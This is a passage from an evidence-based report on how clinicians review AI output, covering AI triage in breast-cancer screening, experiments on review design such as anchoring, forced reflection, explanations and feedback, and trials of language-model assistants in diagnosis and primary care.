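In September 2026, Vara (2026) announced that its software had become the first breast-screening AI certified to report examinations as normal without a radiologist. The European certificate covers organised screening programmes, and at least one radiologist must read every examination that the software does not clear. National guidelines determine whether a programme may use the software. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM, which Vara cites as important evidence, tested a different arrangement, with two radiologists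 for every woman.

A Spanish study by Elías-Cabot and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, compared standard double reading with a strategy in which software cleared low-risk examinations and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. It included 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Cancer detection and recalls both rose by about 15% with the AI strategy, so the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same.

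| | Readers for scans the AI rates low-risk | Readings or scans read | Cancers detected | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, randomised | One | 44% fewer | +29% | +8% (could be chance) |
| PRAIM, observational | Two | No planned reduction | +18% | −2.5% (could be chance) |
| PRAIM, recalculated | None | 57% fewer | +17% | −15% |
| Elías-Cabot and colleagues | None | About two-thirds fewer | +15% | Nearly +15% |

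The different recall figures show that removing readers has no fixed effect on false alarms. It eliminates false alarms among the cleared scans, but AI support may add others among the scans that people still read.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) reports a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. A similar strategy could also have cut human reading there by about 70%, but it would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

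Safety then depends on noticing when the software gets worse. Vara's monitoring system tracks changes in mammography equipment and in daily performance at each site, and returns the site to full human reading if the figures move outside set limits. Such a system can quickly detect that the software has started clearing 70% of scans instead of 60%, but many missed cancers are found only a year or two later, as interval cancers. Spot checks help little because, at the rate in PRAIM's AI group, radiologists would have to reread about 77,000 cleared scans to find ten cancers.

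Britain is proceeding more cautiously. At least one radiologist will still read every scan in EDITH, a trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening that began there in November 2026, according to a Xinhua report (Zhang, 2026). The trial will include nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

### When people choose what to delegate

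A workplace could let people decide which cases to give the machine instead of following a fixed rule. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, using an image-classification task on which the AI was better than the participants. When the AI could pass images to a person, the two together did better than the AI alone, even if the person was poor at the task. When people could pass images to the AI, they delegated badly, and the two together did no better than the AI alone.

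The participants followed a sensible strategy of delegating the images they found difficult, but they were poor at judging which images those were. Fügener and colleagues call this a lack of *metaknowledge*, meaning knowledge of what one knows. Dislike of the AI did not explain the result, as the participants appeared to value its help.

Knowing one's own accuracy would not always be enough either. In the example at the start of this section, people are right on 90% of the cases the machine is confident about and 85% of the others. Someone who knew this but knew nothing about the machine might keep the first group and delegate the second. That division would produce 630 + 195 = 825 correct answers, fewer than the person or the machine would get alone. To delegate well, people need to know where the machine is better than they are, which may have little to do with where they feel unsure.

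The radiologists in PRAIM had practical reasons for choosing when to use the AI viewer. It initially could not enlarge all four images of a woman's breasts at once, a feature that helps with suspicious cases. Colleagues who used different viewers also could not easily see each other's annotations when they met to discuss a case. As a result, some radiologists used the AI for easy examinations but not for difficult ones. In the control group, 3,140 examinations met the criterion for the safety net, but no warning could appear because no radiologist was using the AI viewer.

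### The cases left for people

Routing leaves people with a harder and more varied set of cases. In the example, their accuracy falls from 88.5% on all cases to 85% on the 300 they receive, though their skill has not changed. A manager who compared the two figures might think they had become careless. The machine also looks worse to them than it is, because it is right on only 65% of the cases they see. If its suggestions stay on the screen, people may come to distrust it in general.

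Cancer also becomes less rare in the scans that remain. In PRAIM's AI group, screening found cancer in one in 155 women overall, and in one in 64 of those whose examinations the software did not tag "normal". People miss more targets when targets are rare, so this may help radiologists find cancers. But the change in frequency is small compared with those in the laboratory experiments on rare targets.

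Removing the scans tagged "normal" cuts reading time by a smaller percentage than it cuts the number of scans, because the remaining scans take longer to read. Examinations tagged "normal" made up 59% of the AI group but only about 46% of the reading time.

The opposite problem arises if people still read the low-risk cases separately, because cancer is even rarer there. Among PRAIM examinations tagged "normal", radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the control group. Less careful reading of tagged scans could explain the gap, or the radiologists' choice of which scans to read with AI could. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because there were only 45 cancers across both groups.

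## Changes to the review that raise or lower accuracy

Once a case reaches a reviewer, a designer can still change when the reviewer sees the machine's answer, what appears beside it and what the reviewer learns afterwards. Many of these changes only make reviewers follow the machine more or less often, and whether that helps depends on whether the reviewer or the machine is more accurate. A change that raises the adoption rate or the retention rate without lowering the other is more valuable.

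### Who judges first

People who see the machine's answer first tend to start from it, which is called *anchoring*. People who commit to their own answer first can compare it with the machine's, but they may be reluctant to give it up. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. *First Impressions* (2026) similarly found that AI summaries of customer reviews swayed readers most when they appeared before the reviews.

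Suppose machine-first review gives an adoption rate of 80% and a retention rate of 60%, while human-first review gives an adoption rate of 60% and a retention rate of 80%. For the 1,000 cases used earlier, these invented rates produce the following numbers of correct answers.

| Accuracy alone | Machine-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 85%, machine 80% | 870 | 880 |
| Doctor 80%, machine 85% | 880 | 870 |
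| Doctor 80%, machine 95% | 928 | 898 |

The better order therefore depends on who is more accurate, and stronger machines favour machine-first review.

The best trial with doctors fits this pattern. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025), 70 American physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with theirs and criticise both. One group read the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise those answers.

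| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Human-first | 82% |
| Machine-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most directly affect a patient, the machine-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). But the groups also differed in how they saw the comparison of the two analyses, which appeared automatically in the human-first group and was optional in the machine-first group.

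Human-first review also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of human-first cases, but in only 3% of machine-first cases. The model was told to analyse the case independently, but its input included the physician's answers. A second opinion that copies the first is a poor check because the two are more likely to share errors. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) also found, in simulated consultations with eight models, that a doctor's draft could improve or worsen the model's advice. A simple remedy is for the software to get the model's opinion from the case alone and withhold it until the doctor has answered.

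*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that using AI during diagnosis worked at least as well as consulting it afterwards. However, residents used it during diagnosis and junior specialists used it afterwards, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of training.

Human-first review makes more sense when the machine raises many false alarms. Doraiswamy and Benioff describe a Duke University test of software that looks for swelling and small bleeds in brain scans. The software helped expert radiologists find them but often flagged harmless blurs, and the Duke team advised radiologists to read each scan carefully before using it.

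### Forced reflection

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts quick acceptance of an answer, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. The best-known test of the idea with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after answering on their own, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

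The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| | All meals | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| Forced reflection | 57% | 27% | 67% |

Forced reflection reduced the share of people who followed a wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. But it also seems to have made them reject more correct suggestions, so overall accuracy hardly changed. If the rates in the table held for other systems, forced reflection would lower accuracy when the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. It could still be worthwhile where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

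The study is also known for finding that people who liked and trusted the system less did better when it was wrong. This trade-off between performance and what users like is weaker in the average ratings. Participants found the forced designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the differences in trust and preference were small enough to be due to chance.

On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement for an ingredient, forced reflection clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking. Their accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Other people's rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient to replace.

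Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forced reflection did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which required people to work out the rest. When people had to find shortest routes or correct text, partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better.

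### Explanations

Adding explanations meant to expose an AI's bad reasoning did not reliably improve people's accuracy in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020). The study used beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law-school admission test, with about 100 people in each condition. In judging whether beer reviews were positive, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI alone was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, which was complementarity. Adding an explanation gave 88%, and explanations brought no reliable gain on the other two tasks either.

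In a pilot study, highlighting the words behind the AI's answer made people slightly more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, probably because such explanations support an answer whether or not it is correct. Even a mostly negative review may contain a few warm phrases that the software can highlight as evidence that it is positive. For the law-school questions, the researchers wrote a plausible argument for every option, including the wrong ones. Highlighting evidence for the runner-up answer as well reduced over-reliance in the pilot, but also removed some of the benefit when the AI was right.

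Newer models give more fluent explanations, but the pattern is much the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. The participants had advice from GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the cars.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

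Overall accuracy rose by about three points because most of the advice was correct. People showed no sign of having become better at spotting errors, and every group finished below the 75% accuracy of the AI alone.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, people followed the AI's overall advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. When the verdicts disagreed, people's decisions hardly changed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that people trust the AI more when its verdicts agree, but not that they are wrong to do so in ordinary use, where agreement may be a useful sign of accuracy.

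Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A drug-allergy warning that points to the relevant line in the patient's record meets this condition, but a fluent paragraph about a shadow on an X-ray does not, because the radiologist still has to interpret the shadow. Citations often make checking only somewhat easier, since a passage on the right subject may not prove the answer, as Chanda and colleagues found.

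A poor explanation can also warn reviewers that an answer may be wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who found a model's reasoning helpful tended to assume its answer was correct. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they trusted the answer less, and most of those answers were wrong. Reviewers would lose this warning if developers made explanations more convincing without making the answers more accurate.

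Users' opinions of explanations do not reliably predict the effect of those explanations. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants valued the explanations and spent time looking at them, but accepted about as many suggestions as before and were no more confident in their decisions.

### Confidence displays

A confidence score can help a reviewer if it separates the cases the machine gets right from those it gets wrong. In each of Bansal and colleagues' two sets of 50 reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews it was more confident about and on 18 of the other 25. A reader who followed the AI on the first group and judged the second alone would beat it by getting more than 18 of the second group right.

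The original confidence scores were badly calibrated, so the researchers corrected them using separate data before showing them to anyone. But even perfectly calibrated scores may not help people decide which reviews to check. For example, a program that is right 84% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 84% confidence on every review.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's verdicts on factual claims more often when its certainty was high. Relying on certainty this way is sensible if it tracks accuracy, but it makes confident errors harder to catch. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which covered 206 disagreements between people and an AI, each extra point of a person's own confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after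 allowing for which of the two was right. Displaying the AI's confidence may therefore have little effect on reviewers who are confidently wrong.

### Alerts and critiques

Some systems show the AI's output only when it differs from the reviewer's judgment. This saves reading time and avoids explicitly confirming a shared mistake. The safety net in the German PRAIM study worked roughly this way, warning radiologists only after they had cleared a mammogram that the AI had rated highly suspicious. But a reviewer who knows how such a system works will take the absence of a warning as agreement, so the design doesn't entirely prevent false confirmation. The reviewer also sees the AI's output only when it contradicts her, and if most of those warnings are wrong, she may learn to dismiss them.

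An AI system can also critique the reviewer's draft. Everett and colleagues built critiques into their system because physicians in an earlier study had gained no significant benefit from an unmodified language model. Among physicians who gave their own assessment before seeing the new system's, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues attribute the benefit to the design, because the model alone performed about equally well in both studies.

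That explanation is plausible but unproven. The two studies used the same cases, but 32% of participants in the earlier one had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. The later trial had no group that received the AI's analysis without the critique. It also had no group that was asked to reconsider its answers without AI, so reconsidering alone may account for part of the improvement in the human-first group.

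### Outcome feedback

With outcome feedback, which none of these changes provides, a reviewer finds out whether her decision was right. Over many cases, she could learn where she and the machine are each reliable.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, looked for this effect in the 74 papers from the 2024 review of human-AI combinations. They coded all 370 comparisons for feedback and other conditions that help people learn. Ten studies, which supplied 98 of the comparisons, gave feedback during the main task. Berger and colleagues then estimated complementarity with and without feedback, using a model that averages over different assumptions, including some about publication bias. The table gives the results as Hedges' *g* against the better partner alone, with 95% credible intervals.

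| | With feedback | Without feedback | Estimated difference | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) | 2.4 |
| Studies with AI explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) | 21 |

The Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit a model in which feedback matters than one in which it does not. A factor of 2.4 is weak evidence that feedback matters, and 21 is strong evidence. Among studies without explanations, the factor was 0.6, which is slight evidence that it does not.

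Even strong evidence of a difference does not show that feedback caused it, because none of the studies compared groups with and without feedback. Anything else that distinguished the ten studies could explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues' experiments account for 36 of the 65 comparisons listed for studies with both feedback and explanations. Bansal and colleagues also chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, removed ambiguous reviews and paid bonuses for accuracy. All three choices could favour complementarity.

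Every participant in those experiments received feedback, yet people who saw explanations did no better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. This also undermines the idea that feedback works by making explanations useful. The reanalysis is a good reason to run experiments on feedback, but it does not show that feedback produces complementarity.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four randomised experiments in which people discussed five reasoning questions with a language model. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants got feedback after each conversation, they followed the model that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.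 One of the experiments assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern.

This shows that feedback can teach people which assistant to trust. A reviewer usually has a harder task, because she works with one machine that is mostly right and must learn which of its answers are wrong. If it errs in 2% of cases, she has a 55% chance of seeing no errors in 30 cases, the typical length of the experiments that Berger and colleagues examined.

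Ahn, Almaatouq, Gulabani and colleagues also randomly varied feedback in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021). Feedback increased trust in the AI more reliably than explanations of its predictions did, but both had only modest effects on performance. Trust tended to rise over time with feedback and to fall after following the AI had led to a worse result. A reviewer who reacts strongly to the latest error may start rejecting good advice.

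Feedback at work is also slow and uneven. A radiologist who recalls a healthy woman can learn of the false alarm from the follow-up tests, but if she misses a cancer, she may not find out for a year or two. Because she learns much more about her false alarms than about her misses, she may become too reluctant to recall women. A hospital could correct this by having her read past cases with known outcomes.

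### Training and incentives

Short training is inexpensive, but there is little evidence on how well it works. Physicians in the Pakistani trial still followed planted errors after twenty hours of training. The problem could also be that physicians lack skill in using the model, rather than that they trust it too much. Everett and colleagues note that the earlier study of an unmodified model suggested poor prompting as one reason physicians did worse than the model alone.

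In the cell-classification experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute found that a single sentence telling participants how often the AI was wrong more than halved their errors on the samples it misjudged. But the AI always failed on the same type of sample, so a wary participant could learn to recognise the problem. If the AI's errors were random, the same warning might only make people reject more correct advice.

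Incentives can have a similar problem. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants earned five cents for each correct answer. Someone who copied the AI on all 50 beer reviews would get 42 right and earn $2.10, while someone who ignored it and worked at the average human accuracy would earn $2.05. Reading the reviews took about 14 minutes, so this payment alone gave people almost no reason to read them. The researchers therefore added a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90%, or a dollar for accuracy above 95%, which nobody could earn by copying the AI.

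The experiment had no group without these bonuses, so it doesn't show how much they helped. Employers would also find them hard to copy, because paying for accuracy requires knowing the right answers. Paying only for errors caught is easier, but it would reward reviewers for overruling correct output unless wrong overrides were penalized.

### Evidence from workplaces

Most of the evidence from routine work concerns when radiologists see the software's findings. In both MASAI and PRAIM, some of these findings appeared only after the radiologist's own reading. Cancer detection rose in both studies, but other parts of the process also changed, and neither study compared showing the same information early with showing it late.

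The evidence on forced reflection, explanations, confidence displays, feedback, training and incentives comes from experiments with invented, simulated or past cases. Some participants were professionals, but Berger and colleagues classified the setting of all 370 comparisons they examined as artificial. Airport screeners do get immediate feedback at work on planted images, but only on the kinds of threats that managers choose to plant.

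An extra step may also work less well once it becomes routine. In Everett and colleagues' trial, six of the 43 physicians in the human-first group departed from the procedure in at least one case, some by pasting in the case without their own answers. This happened in a paid, one-hour session with a facilitator present, and a doctor with patients waiting has more reason to skip the step.

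## Doctors working with language models

A man with a fever and aching joints visits a family doctor. A language model could take his history while he waits, suggest diagnoses as he talks, check the treatment plan as the doctor types it, write the note, or draft a reply to the message he sends the next day. The doctor would have to review something different in each case, such as an account of his symptoms, a warning about her own plan, or a reply that will go out under her name.

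### The puzzle of GPT-4 and the physicians

In the best-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their usual references, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the whole answer.

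Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of two points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (2 to 30).

Two failures could explain this result. The physicians may have received worse advice than the researchers, who got the 92% with a prompt they had refined for the task. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and nine of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had used a language model at most once before. Alternatively, the physicians may have received good advice and rejected it. As Sánchez points out, the trial tested neither explanation. The distinction matters because software with built-in prompts would fix only the first problem.

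GPT-4 did help physicians in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, where 92 physicians answered questions about how to manage a patient and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. Everett and colleagues designed the system in *From Tool to Teammate* in response to the lack of benefit found elsewhere, and their physicians scored higher with it than without it.

### Three later trials

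Three randomised trials tested language models at different points in the consultation. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, asked 76 physicians to each diagnose five real cases of rare disease. Some could search the internet, and others could also use RaDaR, a model trained on rare diseases. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. In 140 of them, software listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, studied 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. Two-thirds of the patients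 talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, who received the chatbot's report.

| | Measure | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Correct diagnosis | 28.0% | 49.4% | Not tested on these cases |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Correct diagnosis among up to three | 62.3% | 74.6% | No clear difference from the doctors |
| Tao and colleagues | Length of consultation | 4.4 minutes | 3.1 minutes | Not tested |

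The first two trials show augmentation, but none of the three shows complementarity. In the rare-disease trial, the model alone might well have outperformed the doctors who used it. RaDaR's five suggestions included the right disease for 66.9% of 211 records from the hospital that supplied the trial's cases, but the records and scoring rules differed from the trial's.

The doctors also expressed high confidence in more of their wrong diagnoses when they used RaDaR, 65.9% compared with 27.1% without it. They made fewer errors overall with the model, but confident errors rose from about 20% of all cases (about 39 of 200) to 33% (about 60 of 180). A doctor who is unsure can order another test or refer the patient, so a confident error may do more harm.

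The consultation software ran hidden in the background even when doctors worked without it, so Cusacovich and colleagues could distinguish its influence on doctors from agreement that would have occurred anyway. The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the software's main suggestion.

| | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion visible |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
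| Software wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Agreement rose by about 17 percentage points in both rows. The rise for wrong suggestions could be due to chance, but the pattern is what one would expect if doctors gave the software the same extra weight whether it was right or wrong. They gained overall because it was right in 62% of the consultations.

Nearly all the improvement came from difficult cases. Accuracy rose by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 8 in the easiest. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers classed a case as hard if the unassisted doctors had often failed on it. If a few of those doctors did badly on a case by chance, it would count as hard, and accuracy on it would then seem to improve. The unassisted doctors also could not look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with the software's maker.

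Still, both trials found large gains on cases that doctors find hard. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) argues that clinical AI is reliable only on common conditions and fails on rare ones, leaving doctors with the hardest diagnoses. The rare-disease trial is evidence against this for language models, since physicians improved greatly on cases they had got right only about one time in eight without help.

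### Specialists and the chatbot's report

The Chinese chatbot did much of what a primary-care doctor would do. It interviewed each patient for about three and a half minutes, then gave the specialist a history, one to three preliminary diagnoses and a list of suggested tests. The trial is therefore useful for studying how physicians supervise a diagnostic system. Patients in the "PreA-only" group used the chatbot without help from staff, but they still saw a specialist, as did every other patient in the trial.

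The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each chatbot report. Consultations were 29% shorter than in the group without the chatbot, and patients found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Tao and colleagues tested whether the specialists were copying by training a program to distinguish notes written after a chatbot report from other notes. The program did little better than chance, which is evidence against wholesale copying of text, but a doctor could still adopt the chatbot's diagnosis and write it in her own words.

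When reviewers compared the reports with the specialists' notes, the diagnoses matched in two-thirds of cases. They conflicted in fewer than 6%, and in the rest the specialist had written nothing to compare. A good chatbot would produce high agreement whether the specialists were careful or careless. The trial did not measure whether the final diagnoses were correct, so it cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

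Reviewers rated the chatbot's diagnoses 4.5 out of 5 and those in the notes 2.5. The comparison included blank notes, and a specialist with three minutes per patient may consider much more than she writes down.

### The Kenyan trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed real patients to see whether they recovered. The trial took place in 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide most of the care. AI Consult, a program running on GPT-4o, read the record as the officer filled it in. It showed a green signal if it found no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one. The review was human-first because the software responded to what the officer had already written.

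The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which instead points towards a benefit. The two groups had very different mixes of clinics, and one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of those in the other group. If clinics like that one have more treatment failures for other reasons, the raw percentages make the software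 look worse than it is.

The adjusted estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more, so the difference could be due to chance.

The officers' notes improved. Family physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 70% higher with AI Consult. Some of this improvement may be better wording rather than better care, because officers could copy the software's suggestions into the record. The trial found no clear change in the correct use of antibiotics or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

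### Sound advice that officers did not follow

A panel of experts also examined 1,000 red alerts.

| Question | Experts' findings |
|---|---|
| Was the advice sound? | Definitely 494, mostly 424, neutral 40, unsafe or inappropriate to some degree 42 |
| Did the officer follow it? | Fully 195, partly 573, not at all 232 |
| Was the officer's response justified? | Yes 284, no 716 |

A red alert with sound advice is roughly a case where the machine is right and the person's first answer is wrong or incomplete, so these counts put upper limits on the adoption rate. Officers fully adopted the advice in at most 195 of 918 such cases, or 21%, assuming every alert they followed fully was sound. The limit rises to 84% if following part of the advice also counts, because partial responses were so common. For example, an officer who records a missing temperature but still prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic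 has followed an alert in part.

At most 82 of the 716 unjustified responses were to advice that the experts did not consider sound, so at least 634 were to good advice. The main failure was therefore under-reliance. Over-reliance was rarely possible, because only 42 alerts contained bad advice.

The evidence from Kenya helps with the puzzle in Goh and colleagues' trial. Poor prompting cannot explain what happened in Kenya, because the officers wrote no prompts. The software delivered its advice automatically and experts approved of it, yet officers usually acted on only part of it or none. This supports the second explanation, that people turn down good advice, as something that happens in clinics, but it doesn't establish that it happened in the American trial.

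The officers may have had better reasons than the experts could see. A patient may be unable to afford a drug, or the pharmacy may have run out. An officer in an earlier study of the software complained that it flagged injections in red even when the record showed that the patient was vomiting everything. Changing a plan is also awkward once the officer has explained it to the patient. The experts read the records afterwards, without a patient in front of them or a queue outside, so the figure of 71.6% unjustified responses may be too high.

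### The same clinics a few months earlier

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of nearly identical software, reported much more encouraging results. It covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Physicians who did not know which officers had used the software reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, selected the physicians and helped to write the paper.

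The patients' own reports were less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about four in ten patients answered.

The study also shows that under-reliance can change. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first this was 35–40% both for officers who were meant to see the alerts and for those who were not, so showing the alerts made almost no difference. Some officers in the first group may not have seen them. An infant with low oxygen levels died during this period. The software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, but they did not reliably appear on the screen.

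Penda then made the software faster, sent experienced colleagues to coach the officers, and told each officer how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been chance, to 13%. Penda improved the software and the coaching at the same time, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. The model also determines the rate of unresolved alerts from the record, so officers could lower it just by learning to write notes that clear the alerts.

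The later trial added no incentives to use the software, which may be one reason its results were weaker. Another possible reason is that some officers in its control group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult, since the trial began four days after the earlier study ended and assigned officers to groups afresh. During the earlier study, the share of visits in which the AI group's first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that officers were learning to avoid common mistakes. If they retained what they learned, it would have helped both groups and narrowed the difference between them.

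### Why large gains shrink in the clinic

The two Kenyan studies together show how a real improvement in care can have little visible effect on patients, because most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover even if their treatment is flawed. The reductions that Korom and colleagues reported imply that physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the software and 49% with it. Yet only about 4% of patients felt no better after eight days, and treatment failed for about 2% in the later trial.

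If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and the software prevented 13% of each kind of error, failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Agweyu and colleagues had planned for enough patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. They cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare outcomes such as death and hospital admission would take more than 100,000 patients.

The choice of cases also inflates the gains in experiments. Goh and colleagues left out simple cases, Cusacovich and colleagues picked 40 difficult ones, and Chen and colleagues used only rare diseases. If one in twenty patients at an ordinary clinic is a hard case, a tool that raises accuracy by 40 percentage points on hard cases and has no effect on the rest would raise average accuracy by two points.

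In a written case, a clinician has also already questioned the patient, examined him and selected the findings that matter. In a clinic, the software receives only what the doctor asks about and records. Korom and colleagues describe patient-safety reports in which AI Consult could not have helped because nobody had entered the necessary detail.

The measured benefit of a model also depends on the comparison group, because better care without the model leaves less for it to improve. The Spanish doctors had no references, while the Kenyan officers worked in a network that already ran regular audits and peer review.

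GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably give better advice. But the experts already considered 92% of the red alerts sound, so a better model could improve at most 8% of them. It could help more by finding problems that GPT-4o missed, but this sample of alerts cannot show whether it would.

### Notes and messages that doctors sign

After the consultation, the doctor approves text that the model has written. In *What's Going On With Me*, researchers had GPT-4 rewrite hospital discharge letters so that patients could understand them. Of 860 sentences, 31 (3.6%) were medically wrong. If errors were scattered at random, a letter of 20 sentences would have about an even chance of containing at least one. In 24% of the sentences, GPT-4 had also added information that was not in the discharge letter. A doctor cannot check these additions against the original and has to rely on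 her own knowledge.

Doctors often discard or heavily rewrite the replies that language models draft to patients' messages. In a Dutch trial reported in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies. They started from the draft in 58% of cases, but only 227 replies, about a quarter, kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafted replies, also found that clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them.

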